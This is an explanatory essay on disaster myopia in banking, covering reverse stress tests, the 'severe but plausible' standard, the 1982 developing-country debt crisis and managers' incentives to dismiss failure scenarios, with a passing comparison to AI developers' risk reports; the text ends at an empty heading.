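# Disaster myopia and why firms dismiss their own failure scenarios

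## What is a firm asked to do when it must describe its own failure?

Disaster myopia is a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare, very damaging shocks. The economists Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring named it in the 1980s in their work on bank lending. It matters when someone asks a firm to describe how it could collapse, because the firm must also judge whether that collapse could really happen. Bank supervisors have asked banks to do this for years, and most of the evidence on how firms respond comes from banking. AI developers now face a similar request, to explain how their own systems could cause a catastrophe and how likely that is. Some respond in published risk reports, where the developer is again the first to judge which paths to catastrophe are plausible.

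### Capital, insolvency and two kinds of test

A bank lends money that it has mostly borrowed from other people. A hypothetical bank has 40 in business loans, 50 in mortgages and 10 in cash, for total assets of 100. It owes 90 to depositors and bondholders. The remaining 10 is its capital, the funding that belongs to its owners and that it never has to repay. Farag, Harland and Nixon explain in *Bank capital and liquidity* (2013) that capital is a source of funding whose special property is that it can absorb losses. They warn against thinking of it as money in a vault, as the common phrase "holding capital" suggests.

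If business borrowers fail to repay 4, the bank's assets fall from 100 to 96. It still owes 90, so its capital falls from 10 to 6. The owners bear this loss, and the depositors lose nothing. If losses exceed 10, the bank owes more than it has and is insolvent.

A bank can also fail by running out of cash. If depositors want 15 back tomorrow and the bank has 10 in cash, it cannot pay, even if all its loans are good, because the borrowers do not have to repay for years. Farag and colleagues call this cash-flow insolvency, to distinguish it from balance-sheet insolvency. Either kind can cause the other. Creditors who doubt a bank's capital withdraw their money, and a bank that sells assets quickly to raise cash takes losses that reduce its capital.

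A stress test starts from a scenario and works out the loss. Suppose the scenario is a recession in which one business loan in ten goes bad and the bank recovers nothing on it. The bank loses 4, has 6 left and survives.

A reverse stress test runs the other way. It starts from the failure, here a loss of 10, and the bank has to work out what could cause it. One answer is a recession in which a quarter of the business loans go bad. Another is the milder recession, with one business loan in ten lost, if 12 per cent of the mortgages fail at the same time: 4 from the businesses and 6 from the homeowners. There are many more, and only somebody who knows the bank well can find the ones that matter. (The target need not be outright ruin; the ECB (2026), the euro area's central bank, had 110 banks look for geopolitical events that would cost them a set slice of their capital.)

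In practice the fatal loss is probably smaller than 10. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, defines failure for this purpose as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business. According to the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2023), this may happen well before the firm runs out of money, for instance when trading partners want to end their contracts or shareholders refuse to put in more money. The invented bank might do better to ask what would cause a loss of 6 or 7.

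A bank cannot pass a reverse stress test in the way it can pass an ordinary one, because its capital is finite and an honest search will always find a scenario that exhausts it. People can still disagree about how likely that scenario is, but they do so after the bank has described how it would fail. In an ordinary stress test, they argue about likelihood earlier, when they choose the scenario.

### "Severe but plausible"

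Supervisors sometimes choose the scenarios and give every bank the same one. For its internal tests, a bank chooses its own, and the official guidance on how to choose is essentially that the scenario should be "severe but plausible". The Basel Committee, the international body that sets common standards for bank supervisors, still uses the phrase in its current guidelines, *Stress testing* (2026).

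"Severe" pushes the bank towards worse events, while "plausible" pulls it back towards familiar ones, and the Basel Committee's definition attaches no probability to either. A banker who has lived through something like a recession in which a quarter of business loans fail will probably agree that it is severe but plausible. One who has spent fifteen calm years in lending may find it absurd, and neither is misusing the phrase. The Committee adds that a bank's own scenarios should reflect its board's risk appetite, meaning the amount of risk the directors have decided the bank will bear, so the people who chose the strategy also set the standard for judging its dangers.

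In Britain, the PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* chapter requires a firm to identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and "assess the likelihood" that they could occur. The firm must then take measures if the risk of failure is "unacceptably high" relative to its own risk appetite or tolerance. The firm therefore judges both how likely failure is and what likelihood is too high. Senior management or the governing body reviews and approves the result at least once a year.

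Similar rules apply outside questions of capital, to keeping important services running through a disruption. According to the Investment Association (2024), the trade body of British fund managers, a firm must be able to stay within the limits it has set for each service in a severe but plausible disruption. It is not expected to do so in scenarios that are "too severe or are implausible". That is reasonable, since no firm can prepare for everything, but it also means that if a scenario is judged implausible, the firm doesn't have to be able to stay within its limits in that scenario.

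Would a number settle the matter? The PRA does use numbers for some risks. In guidance that takes effect on 1 January 2027, the PRA (2026) expects banks to assess their staff pension schemes against a stress with no more than a 1 in 200 chance of happening within a year. For operational risk, which covers such things as fraud and system failures, it wants a standard comparable to 99.9 per cent confidence over a year, or roughly a 1-in-1,000 event. A number like this pins down the word "plausible", but the bank still has to work out which event has a probability of 1 in 200, and rare events leave few data to work from. (Rarity also depends on the period. If each year is independent of the last, a 1-in-200 event has nearly a one in ten chance of turning up at least once in twenty years, which is well within a banker's career.)

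The Basel Committee wants banks to explain and document any important risk that they leave out of their scenarios, and to make the design of the scenarios transparent to their supervisors. But a firm still gives the first account of how it could fail, and it knows its business better than anyone who might contradict it.

### What a firm can do with a failure path

Suppose the invented bank has found that losing a quarter of its business loans would make it fail. If it halves its business lending to 20, the same recession would cost it 5 and it would survive. The PRA has this sort of response in mind when it tells firms to devise realistic measures and to consider changing the business plan. But the bank would start losing income immediately. If it makes a profit of 1 a year, 0.6 of it from business lending, halving that lending would cost it 0.3 a year, nearly a third of its profit.

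The bank can also accept the risk openly. Its directors record that a recession of this kind would end the bank and that they have decided to live with that risk. This doesn't reduce the bank's income, but somebody has to sign the statement, the supervisor may want to discuss it, and creditors who hear of it may ask for better terms or withdraw their money.

The directors can instead call the path implausible. The lending goes on, the profit stays at 1, and nobody has to sign an alarming document. This is the only response with no immediate downside. If the directors are wrong, the losses come later, and some may fall on people outside the bank.

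The verdict may be right, depending on how often such a recession comes. If it comes once in ten years on average, giving up 0.3 a year means paying about 3 for each failure averted, which is cheap for a bank with a capital of 10. If it comes once in a thousand years, the price is about 300, and a board that paid it would be wasting its owners' money. These figures leave out the harm that a failure does to everyone else, which would raise the amount worth paying. The two cases differ only in the probability of the recession, which is the figure the bank is least able to check.

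### What banks did before 2008

The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) gives the best general account of how banks used this freedom, in an opening review of how stress tests performed in the financial crisis. The Committee found that, before the crisis, scenarios that banks labelled "severe" typically produced estimated losses of no more than a quarter's earnings, and usually much less. For the invented bank, which earns 1 a year and has capital of 10, a quarter's earnings is 0.25. It could take forty losses of that size in a row, earning nothing in between, before its capital ran out.

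Some of this mildness came from the methods. Banks' models relied on past statistical relationships, and because the recent past had been calm, they gave little weight to severe shocks. Scenarios copied from earlier crises could not cover products that had not existed then. Banks also tended to test one business line or one type of risk at a time, so they missed how losses could occur together. In the invented bank, a test of business loans alone would show a loss of 4, even if the bank could also lose 6 on mortgages in the same year.

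Methods don't explain everything, because some people inside the banks did propose harsher scenarios. The Basel Committee reported that risk managers at many banks had difficulty getting senior managers to support these scenarios, and that boards and senior managers often regarded extreme or innovative scenarios as implausible. Most senior managers saw little value in reverse stress tests because they thought the event had only a remote chance of happening. That objection is odd, since reverse stress tests are meant to find events beyond the normal range.

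Sometimes people elsewhere in the same firm had the relevant knowledge. The Committee noted that some retail lenders were already cutting back on American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) while traders remained too optimistic about securities backed by those loans. A test that brought both groups together should have exposed the disagreement. At some banks, however, the staff who measure and limit risk ran the stress tests largely alone, and the staff who earn the revenue often believed the results were not credible.

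Klaas Knot, who led the Committee's working group on the subject, gave a blunter account. In *Stress tests were ignored in lead-up to crisis, Basel risk head says*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net, he relayed what stress test designers had told the group. They said they could design whatever they liked, but the board and senior management were not interested, and when they tried something severe, "we were almost laughed away".

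Knot had met the same attitude as director of supervision policy at the Dutch central bank. In spring 2007 he and his colleagues asked all the Dutch banks about their conduits, which were separate companies that banks had set up to hold assets. The conduits paid for the assets by selling short-term debt to investors and replacing it as it fell due. The supervisors asked what would happen if investors stopped buying that debt altogether. They thought that a bank would have to take the conduit's assets back to protect its own reputation. By Knot's account there was "a huge fight", and the banks refused to do the calculation. They considered it irrelevant because they believed there would always be a market at some price. Within about a year the market had dried up, and many of the institutions had to finance their conduits or take the assets back.

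This is one supervisor's recollection, given after events had proved him right, and it leaves out the banks' side. By his account, the banks refused to do a calculation the supervisors had asked for, though the request didn't require them to change anything or even to agree that the event was likely.

The review has its own limits. The Committee drew on talks with the industry, questionnaires, workshops and what supervisors already knew, and it wrote of "many" and "most" banks without counting them. It also wrote in the middle of the crisis, when the rejected scenarios that had come true were well known but nobody was collecting those that had not.

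### Three explanations

One possible reason capable directors call a path to failure implausible is that they sincerely think it is less likely than it is. This is disaster myopia in the strict sense, and it fits parts of the 2009 review well, especially the long calm and the models fitted to data from it. A Dutch banker who had never seen the market for conduit debt close may have been unable to take the possibility seriously.

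Incentives are a different explanation. Directors may suspect that the path to failure is real, or may avoid finding out, because admitting it would hurt their interests. The Basel Committee comes close to this view when it says that senior management's support is particularly valuable where a test reveals weaknesses "that the bank finds costly to address". The refusal to calculate also fits, because a completed calculation leaves a number on file that somebody may later ask about. A bank that thinks an event is impossible may begrudge the time, but it has little reason to fear the result.

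Directors also sometimes dismiss a scenario because it really is remote, and they are right to do so. People can imagine endless ruinous scenarios, and a board that acted on all of them would have no business left. Even if a dismissed catastrophe later happens, that does not prove the directors were careless, since an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 sometimes occurs. A fair test of their judgement would need a record of all the failure paths that boards dismissed, including those that never happened, and the 2009 review contains no such record.

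The explanations can also apply to the same board at the same time. A director who would lose by believing in a danger may find it easy to believe sincerely that the danger is small. The board's minutes would describe the scenario as "implausible" whether the directors had misjudged it, dismissed it because that was convenient, or assessed it correctly.

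## How does disaster myopia arise, and why does it last?

A banker who calls a ruinous recession implausible may well be sincere. Guttentag and Herring wanted to know how capable people come to believe this, and why they keep believing it as the danger grows. In 1984 they published a general theory of how a financial system becomes more fragile during long periods without a shock. *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) then applied the theory to the large banks that had lent heavily to developing countries in the 1970s and faced ruin when those countries stopped paying in 1982.

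Their explanation starts with the individual banker's psychology. That alone would not be enough, because one would expect some of the bank's competitors, creditors and supervisors to correct a mistaken banker. Much of the essay is about why they don't.

### Risk and uncertainty

Guttentag and Herring borrow a distinction from the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight. Under pure risk, people know the probability of an event with complete confidence, as they do for the toss of a fair coin. Under pure uncertainty, they know nothing about the probability. Almost everything that matters to a bank falls between the two. The banker has some evidence and can estimate the probability, but may not have much confidence in the estimate.

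A rare event can still be close to pure risk. Guttentag and Herring give the example of a plain that floods about once every twenty-five years. If the land and climate stay the same, three hundred years of records will contain about twelve floods, enough for a decent estimate of the probability. Nobody can estimate the probability of a banking crisis this way, because the economy usually changes a good deal between crises. People can work out the odds of a coin toss without records because they understand how a coin works, but nobody understands an economy well enough to do the same for a crisis.

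Guttentag and Herring define a shock as a very infrequent event with very large potential effects, such as a default by a whole class of borrowers or a run by depositors. Because shocks are so rare, their probability is mostly a matter of uncertainty. Guttentag and Herring claim that bankers tend to underestimate this probability, although uncertainty alone would presumably lead some to overestimate it.

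### How a long calm lowers the estimate

They trace the bias to two mental shortcuts. One is the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually works, since common events are easier to recall than rare ones. But people also find an event harder to recall the longer ago it last happened, which may have little to do with its probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the habit in ten experiments with 1,500 people, even where the subjects could have worked out the true odds. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found it again when they surveyed 3,000 homeowners in flood-prone or earthquake-prone areas about their insurance.

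The other shortcut, the threshold heuristic, is to treat a probability as zero once it seems low enough. Directors cannot discuss every possible disaster, so they need some cut-off. Guttentag and Herring accept that no bank can prepare for nuclear war, but they object when bankers are just as fatalistic about hazards they could reduce, such as the amount they have lent to one country.

Together, the two shortcuts make the estimated probability fall as the last shock recedes, and eventually drop to zero. Meanwhile the bank takes on more exposure and keeps less capital. Suppose the invented bank, with its capital of 10, lends 20 to foreign governments, and a wave of defaults would cost it 30 per cent of that money. It would lose 6 and survive. After a generation without defaults, it is lending 30 and has let its capital fall to 8. The same wave, no more likely than before, would now cost it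 9, and it would fail. If the other banks have done the same, the whole system is more fragile.

This evidence comes from laboratory subjects and householders, and Guttentag and Herring cite no experiments on bankers. A bank employs economists and keeps files, so it should depend less on what its staff happen to remember, though whether it does depends on how it uses the files.

### What thirty quiet years are worth

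Some of the fall in the estimate is justified, and a small calculation shows how much. A banker might think the chance of a shock is about 5 per cent a year but be far from sure. Statisticians can express this belief as a Beta(1,19) distribution, which spreads the banker's confidence over all possible yearly probabilities and has an average of 5 per cent. Somebody who had watched for twenty years and seen one shock would hold roughly the same belief.

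Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, then gives an estimate of 1/(20 + n) after n more years without a shock. Suppose also that the bank's directors ignore any probability below 2 per cent.

| Quiet years | Bayesian estimate | Figure the directors act on | Chance of so long a calm if the true rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | – |
| 10 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 66% |
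| 20 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 44% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29% |
| 40 | 1.7% | 0 | 20% |

The estimate reaches 2 per cent after thirty quiet years and falls below it the year after, when the shock drops off the directors' agenda. If the true probability is 4 per cent, there is still a 29 per cent chance of thirty quiet years in a row (0.96 to the power of 30). Ordinary luck can therefore lead the directors to ignore a danger that comes, on average, every twenty-five years.

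The Bayesian estimate never reaches zero, because 1/(20 + n) stays positive however large n becomes. Guttentag and Herring write in a footnote that when shocks are very far apart, Bayesian reasoning leads to the same behaviour as the availability heuristic, with an estimate that eventually reaches zero, but that doesn't hold here. The last step, from 1.7 per cent to zero, comes entirely from the threshold. Directors who believed the yearly chance was 1.7 per cent would have good reason to ask what the shock would cost them, since that is more than three times the 1-in-200 chance in the stress that the PRA wants banks to apply to their own staff pension schemes.

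If the world is stable, it is reasonable for the estimate to fall. Thirty quiet years are much more probable at a true rate of 1 per cent (74 per cent) than at 4 per cent (29 per cent), so anyone who has lived through them should move their estimate towards the lower rate. How far depends on what else they know. Somebody with two hundred years of records containing eight shocks would start at 4 per cent, and thirty quiet years would lower the estimate only to 8/230, or about 3.5 per cent. The estimate of the banker in the table falls from 5 per cent to 2 because it takes so little earlier history into account. People may ignore earlier history because they have forgotten it or because they have decided that the world has changed and it no longer applies. The second reason can be perfectly sensible.

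But if the world has changed, the quiet years may be poor evidence too. Guttentag and Herring give the example of lending to kings. In the fourteenth century Edward III of England defaulted on a vast loan and ruined the three largest banks of the age, all Florentine. The Medici knew the danger and strictly prohibited lending to sovereigns in the agreements that set up their branches. Then they began to make exceptions, and defaults by Charles the Bold and Edward IV contributed to their bank's decline.

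Most sovereigns repaid carefully while their debts were small, often with newly borrowed money. Each repayment reassured the lenders, who lent more, and the temptation to default presumably grew with the debt. The formula 1/(20 + n) assumes that the true probability of default stays fixed while the banker learns about it. But when lending makes default more likely, the banker's estimate can fall with each year that passes without a default, even as the true probability rises.

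### The loans that went bad in 1982

The 1920s had already followed this pattern. Foreign borrowers sold about eight hundred bond issues in the United States between 1920 and 1930, with no major default. Only two issues had any interruption in payments, and they kept paying interest, one until 1929 and the other until 1932. By 1937, 84 per cent of the bonds from that decade were in some degree of default.

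Four decades later, most of the bankers who remembered this no longer worked in banking. The price of oil rose sharply from 1973, and many developing countries had to borrow to pay for imports. The oil exporters deposited their new dollars with banks, which lent them on. According to *The LDC Debt Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, the American agency that insures bank deposits, Latin America's total debt rose from about $29 billion at the end of 1970 to $159 billion in 1978 and $327 billion in 1982.

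International lending looked both profitable and safe to anyone who judged by recent experience. In a survey by the Group of 30, a body of bankers and officials, two-thirds of banks said they earned more on international than on domestic lending. Citibank's yearly losses from 1971 to 1980 averaged 0.29 per cent of its foreign loans and 0.70 per cent of its domestic ones.

The banks had also protected themselves against the obvious danger of rising interest rates. Most of the loans carried floating rates, which the banks reset every few months in line with the market, so the borrowers would bear any increase. When American rates reached record levels in the early 1980s, the borrowers could not afford the payments. Floating rates had replaced a danger the banks were watching with one they had largely discounted. Guttentag and Herring call this second danger a transfer shock, in which foreign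 borrowers become much less able or willing to turn their local money into the currency they owe. Even a healthy Mexican firm with plenty of pesos cannot repay a dollar loan if its country has run out of dollars.

On 12 August 1982, Mexico's finance minister told the American authorities that the country could not make a payment due four days later on its $80 billion debt. By October 1983, according to the FDIC, 27 countries had rescheduled their bank debts or were doing so.

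According to Guttentag and Herring, nine large American banks had loans to public and private borrowers in Brazil equal to 48.8 per cent of their capital in December 1982, four months after the crisis broke. Their loans to borrowers in Mexico equalled another 45.2 per cent. A loss of 30 per cent on both would have taken more than a quarter of the banks' capital, and a total loss would have taken nearly all of it. At eight of these banks, according to the FDIC, loans to all developing countries rose from 228 per cent of capital in 1977 to 264 per cent in 1981. At the 1981 level, a loss of 38 per cent on those loans would have wiped out their capital.

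National banks in the United States could lend no more than 10 per cent of their capital to any one borrower, a limit that might have prevented heavy lending to a single country. In 1979, however, their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that public bodies in the same country could count as separate borrowers if each had its own means of repayment and used the loan for its own business. A bank could therefore lend to twenty Brazilian public bodies and record twenty modest risks, even though all the borrowers depended on the same national supply of foreign currency. Guttentag and Herring think that banks had particular trouble accounting for this kind of connection, and that they also discounted the chance of several large countries getting into difficulties together. Banks made a similar mistake before 2008 when they tested each business line separately.

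### Had the bankers forgotten?

Loan prices offer some evidence of what lenders believed. Banks charge foreign borrowers a spread, or margin above a benchmark interest rate, part of which should compensate for the chance of default. The economist Sebastian Edwards used the spreads on loans to five Latin American countries between 1976 and 1980 to estimate the default probabilities that lenders perceived. According to Guttentag and Herring, he found that the perceived probability rose significantly only for Venezuela, rose slightly for Brazil, and fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay. They think the true probability of a major shock was, if anything, rising in those years.

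Disaster myopia could explain that pattern, but so could competition, because lenders also cut spreads to win business. In the Group of 30's survey, 70 per cent of respondents rated aggressive pricing by newcomers as a very important pressure on spreads. Bankers who worried about the risk might therefore have charged as little as complacent ones in order to stay in the market.

There is also evidence that the banks had not forgotten the defaults of the 1930s, or at least that they priced loans as if they remembered them. Ozler (1992), in *Have Commercial Banks Ignored History?*, found that those defaults had a statistically significant effect on the terms that banks later gave countries. Another version of the study, with the same title, reports that in the 1970s past defaulters paid higher spreads than other countries, as did countries that had reneged on large portions of their debt. Newly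 independent countries paid as much as the past defaulters.

This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which bankers forget the last disaster. It counts less against a version in which they remember the facts but fail to apply them. A bank that doesn't expect another general wave of defaults can charge past defaulters more than their neighbours and still charge everyone too little. *Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) refers to this kind of failure as "this time is different": investors miss the next crisis because they don't see how much the boom before it resembles earlier ones. Bankers in the 1970s could easily find differences from the 1930s. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in difficulty, had not existed then, and a banker could point to it as a reason why the old defaults were no guide.

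### Why competition does not correct the error

Guttentag and Herring argue that competition does little to remove banks that misjudge rare shocks, because a bank that ignores such shocks completely may prosper for decades. Their argument qualifies an assumption economists often make, that banks that misjudge a danger lose money and those that judge it well survive.

Suppose a shock would cost a lender 30 per cent of a loan and has a true probability of 4 per cent a year. The expected loss is 0.04 times 30, or 1.2 per cent of the loan each year, so the lender should add at least 1.2 percentage points to the interest rate and put the money aside. A rival that treats the probability as zero adds nothing, so borrowers go to the rival for the lower rate.

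The rival has a two-in-three chance of getting through ten years without a shock (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66). During that time it looks like the better bank, with more customers and no losses. Over twenty-five years, in which one shock is expected on average, it still has a 36 per cent chance of avoiding one. The prudent lender may have lost its business long before then. Even a banker who followed Bayes's rule through thirty quiet years would charge 0.6 points for the risk, half of what it warrants, and would still lose the loan to a lender who charged nothing for it.

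Banks are strongly tempted to go along. If the invented bank's business loans, which total 40, were all of this kind, the premium would bring in 0.48 a year, nearly half its profit of 1. The shock would cost it 12, more than its capital.

New lenders made the problem worse in the 1970s. Between 1973 and 1980, an average of 66 financial institutions a year entered the international loan market for the first time. As they pushed margins down, established banks could protect their return on capital by holding less capital. If the invented bank's profit falls from 1 to 0.8, its return drops from 10 per cent to 8. If it then lets its capital shrink from 10 to 8, the return goes back to 10 per cent (ignoring interest on the funding that replaces the capital). Shareholders see the same return as before, but the bank can only absorb smaller losses. Once enough banks have done this, the lower level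 of capital becomes normal, and other banks price their loans to match.

Herring and Susan Wachter later found the same habit in property lending. Herring told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, that after a long spell without trouble, lenders feel they can ask for less collateral and charge lower premiums and fees without taking greater risk.

Outside investors did little to restrain the banks before 1982. The FDIC found that the market had not significantly marked down large banks' shares in the years before the crisis, and rating agencies kept most of these banks in the top grade until 1981. But the FDIC also cites a study which found that syndicated loans (loans made jointly by several banks) to Latin America between 1966 and 1979 were associated with significant losses for the lending banks' shareholders. Some investors apparently saw a problem, but the banks kept lending.

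### The belief in a quick exit

Loan officers had their own reasons to keep lending, including how banks paid them and how often they changed jobs. But Guttentag and Herring doubt that loan officers could have set a whole bank's policy unless senior management also thought the danger was manageable. Many senior managers did, because they believed the bank could withdraw in time.

Guttentag and Herring call this the policy of revocable commitments. The bank lends for short periods, watches the borrower and declines to renew the loan when trouble appears. Citibank explained in its 1981 annual report that shorter loans reduced country risk because they let the bank adjust its exposure as conditions changed. A banker who believes this has little reason to spend money finding out how likely a default is over the next ten years, because the bank plans to have stopped lending to the borrower by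 then.

Lending for short terms so as to get out quickly can work for one bank. Suppose ten banks have each lent a country 10 for six months, and the country has 15 in foreign currency. The first bank to leave gets its 10 back, the second gets 5, and the other eight get nothing. Each bank may have sincerely told its directors that it could be out within six months. To conclude that all ten could is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that all members of a group can do together what any one of them can do.

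A well-informed bank that tries to pass its loans to others is also likely to cause a loss of confidence in the country. After that, no bank can leave, and even a six-month loan has no definite repayment date. The Dutch banks that thought their conduits would always find buyers for new debt held a similar belief as borrowers.

### Safety in numbers

A government may let one bank fail, but it will find this much harder if every large bank has made the same loans, since they would all fail together. Banks therefore have a reason to herd, keeping their capital ratios and their exposure to each country close to those of their rivals. Guttentag and Herring think bankers are right to expect more help if they herd. This expectation is an implicit guarantee, since no contract promises a rescue, and it gives banks less reason to study a danger that somebody else will partly pay for.

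Guttentag and Herring concede that expected government help can also lead to excessive exposure, even when bankers judge the odds correctly. In the earlier example, the bank has loans of 40 and would lose 12 in a shock, which has a true probability of 4 per cent. If the owners expect the government to bear three-quarters of the loss, they need to cover only the remaining 3, and a premium of 0.3 points is enough. An outsider who saw that premium but did not know about the expected rescue would conclude that the bank put the probability at 1 per cent.

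American banks had some grounds for expecting help. L. William Seidman, who advised President Ford and later chaired the FDIC, recalled that the whole Ford administration had told the large banks that recycling oil money to poorer countries was beneficial, and "perhaps a patriotic duty". After 1982 the regulators did not make the banks set aside large reserves against the loans. If they had, by Seidman's account, seven or eight of the ten largest might have counted as insolvent. In 1987 Citicorp, Citibank's parent company, became the first major bank to recognise a heavy loss. No large American bank failed because of these loans. Sims and Romero, in *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s*, suggest that the delay in recognising losses may have weakened market discipline and encouraged excessive risk-taking in later decades. Lending with the herd proved fairly safe, but this doesn't show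 that bankers were counting on that safety beforehand, and the FDIC says nobody knows how far such a belief drove the lending.

A guarantee of this kind protects a bank's creditors much better than its shareholders or managers. Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank that funded most of its long-term lending with short-term borrowing, suffered a run in May 1984 after a rumour that it was near bankruptcy. Nine days later the authorities explicitly guaranteed all its creditors. The run continued, and other banks told Guttentag and Herring that this was because the guarantee lacked sufficient legal safeguards. The creditors were protected, but the shareholders and managers lost heavily, so a director would have been wrong to count on a rescue to protect either group.

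### When the warnings arrive

The banks were warned. Arthur Burns, chairman of the Federal Reserve, criticised them in April 1977 for taking excessive risks in poorer countries. Senate staff worried that year that the lending could endanger the whole banking system. The FDIC notes that even people who favoured some caution often dismissed such statements as exaggerated, and in 1979 an editorial in the *American Banker* called the debt situation a "major nonproblem". Regulators sent warning letters to the boards of lending banks and began to comment on heavy exposures in their examination reports. The outstanding loans of the eight largest banks still rose from about $36 billion at the end of 1978 to $55 billion at the end of 1982.

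Guttentag and Herring were among those who gave warning. In May 1980 they wrote that the probability of a shock appeared to have risen, and in June 1981 they argued in the *ABA Banking Journal*, a trade magazine, that a global debt crisis was looming. Jack Guenther, the Citibank senior vice-president who reported the bank's low losses on foreign loans, disagreed. Mexico stopped paying its debts fourteen months after the article appeared. Guenther's figures were presumably accurate, but the dispute was about whether low losses in one decade were good evidence about the next.

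Guttentag and Herring use cognitive dissonance to explain why people keep a mistaken belief despite new evidence against it. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when new information casts doubt on their past decisions. They can relieve it by ignoring the information, rejecting it or changing some other belief so that the old decision still looks wise. A banker who has lent half the bank's capital to one country has a strong motive to defend that decision in this way. Guttentag and Herring add that bankers are probably no more prone to this than university professors or civil servants.

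Their evidence is the lending just before the collapse. They quote an International Monetary Fund finding that all the developing countries without oil that had restructured their bank debts between 1978 and the autumn of 1983, or were still doing so, had first gone through a very rapid increase in bank loans. Some of the money financed capital flight, as residents who had lost faith in their government moved their savings abroad. Much of this flight capital went into accounts at large international banks, which should have noticed that their new depositors came from the countries they were lending to.

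In the same essay, Guttentag and Herring offer another explanation, which they call "quicksand". A bank with a large loan outstanding may lend more to keep the borrower from defaulting, because an immediate loss worries it more than a larger one later. A banker in this position may see the danger perfectly well. Both self-deception and quicksand would produce a surge of loans just before a crisis, so the surge alone doesn't show which one caused it.

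Guttentag and Herring think supervisors are likely to share the optimism of the banks they oversee rather than consider warnings with more detachment. U.S. supervisors adopted a "measure and confront" approach, which required banks to know their exposure to each country, only after that exposure had become very large. They then required extra capital mostly for exposure to countries already in difficulty.

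### A hypothesis nobody can demonstrate

Guttentag and Herring don't treat the losses in the crisis as proof of myopia, because a bank could reply that it had correctly put the chance of a default at 1 per cent and had been unlucky. In the Beta example, a shock in the thirty-first year nearly doubles the estimate, from 2.0 per cent to 2/51, or 3.9 per cent, but it doesn't show what the true probability was.

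They therefore admit that nobody can demonstrate excessive exposure to a shock of unknown probability, either before or after the shock happens. Disaster myopia is only one possible cause of excessive exposure, so nobody can demonstrate it either. This is a serious concession for a theory about people misjudging probabilities, because nobody can observe the true probability. Later researchers have looked for forecasting errors in data where forecasts can be checked. Bhojraj, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025), for example, found in *Imperfect Expectations in Loan Loss Forecasts* that banks' forecasts of loan losses overreact to current conditions.

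Guttentag and Herring also tried to guard against hindsight by devoting much of the essay to a shock that had not yet happened, a loss of confidence that would spread from bank to bank and cut off the short-term borrowing on which the largest banks relied. The last general episode had been in the 1930s, relying on such borrowing was profitable in the meantime, and nobody could estimate the danger objectively. They wrote that they could not show such a shock would occur. Two decades later the market for the conduits' debt did dry up. The essay deserves limited credit for this, because it gave neither a date nor a probability, and those three conditions must also hold in many markets that never collapse.

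They answer their own objection by comparing the diagnosis of disaster myopia to medicine. Doctors recognised many diseases by their symptoms, and sometimes by the conditions in which they appeared, well before anyone could identify the cause. They argue that a judgement about disaster myopia can likewise be valid, even if it is never conclusive. The most useful symptom they name is a lack of information about exposure. A bank that has not worked out how much it would lose in a default has probably given no thought to how likely the default is. An outsider can check whether the bank has worked out that loss without knowing the true probability of default. In the 1970s, banks routinely made loans without adequate figures for the borrowing country's total foreign debt.

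The bank's managers may never have thought to ask for the figures, or they may have preferred not to see them.

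## Why would managers call a failure path they have found implausible?

A few years before the 2008 crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised British banks, began a series of seminars with banks on stress testing. At the first meeting, officials asked what stresses the banks routinely tested for. The stresses were very modest, and the officials asked why. Andrew Haldane, the Bank's executive director for financial stability, later told the story in a speech, *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009). He said the officials wondered whether the answer would be disaster myopia or the difficulty of working out how losses spread between banks.

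One of the bankers offered a simpler explanation, which was that nobody had an incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. If a shock that bad came, the people who had run the test would very likely lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the authorities would have to step in anyway to save the bank and others like it. The other bankers stared at their shoes and the officials were aghast, but after the crisis Haldane called the banker "spot-on".

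This is a single banker's remark, and Haldane retold it after events had made it look wise. It still deserves some weight because the banker was making an admission to his supervisors that could only embarrass his employer, and nobody in Haldane's account contradicted him.

The banker's reasoning has a gap, though. Somebody who would lose a job in a shock ought to want to see the shock coming.

### What silence is worth

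Suppose a manager runs a lending business and expects to stay for three years. Each year there is a 4 per cent chance of a shock, which would end both the manager's bonuses and the job. The manager earns a bonus of 1 in each year without a shock. Staff have found that a shock would do the firm terrible damage. If the manager says nothing, the expected bonuses are 0.96 + 0.96² + 0.96³, or 2.77. If the manager tells the board, the board halves the business and the bonus with it, so the expected total is 1.38.

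For the firm's owners, the larger business earns 1 more a year than the smaller one but loses 50 more in a shock. With a 4 per cent chance of a shock each year, the expected extra loss is 2 a year, so the manager's silence costs the firm 1 a year on average.

The manager wants to avoid a shock, but disclosure doesn't prevent one. It only makes the firm smaller before the shock arrives. The manager loses the job whether the firm loses 50 or 100, and disclosure halves every bonus until then.

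Suppose disclosure protected the job because the smaller business was safe enough for the manager to keep working and collecting half a bonus even after a shock. Disclosure would then be worth 1.5 to the manager, still much less than 2.77. The manager would prefer it only if the chance of a shock were above about 31 per cent a year. The owners would prefer the smaller business at anything above 2 per cent, so between those two rates the manager gains from staying silent at the firm's expense.

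The banker's other point, about the state stepping in, changes the owners' figures. If the government bears three-quarters of the extra 50, the owners lose only 12.5 in a shock, or 0.5 a year on average. The larger business earns them 1 a year, so they are now better off with it, and a board that served them faithfully might also prefer not to hear the warning. Haldane argues that the banks whose failure would do the most harm have the weakest incentive to study ruinous losses, because a government can least credibly promise to let them fail.

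The pay example assumes that the manager has no conscience, owns no shares in the firm and knows the probability exactly, and that nobody else will ever raise the alarm. The manager's calculation would be different if the firm held back bonuses for ten years. The example shows that the manager would earn more by keeping quiet, but it doesn't show that anyone keeps quiet for that reason.

### Buying the bad news

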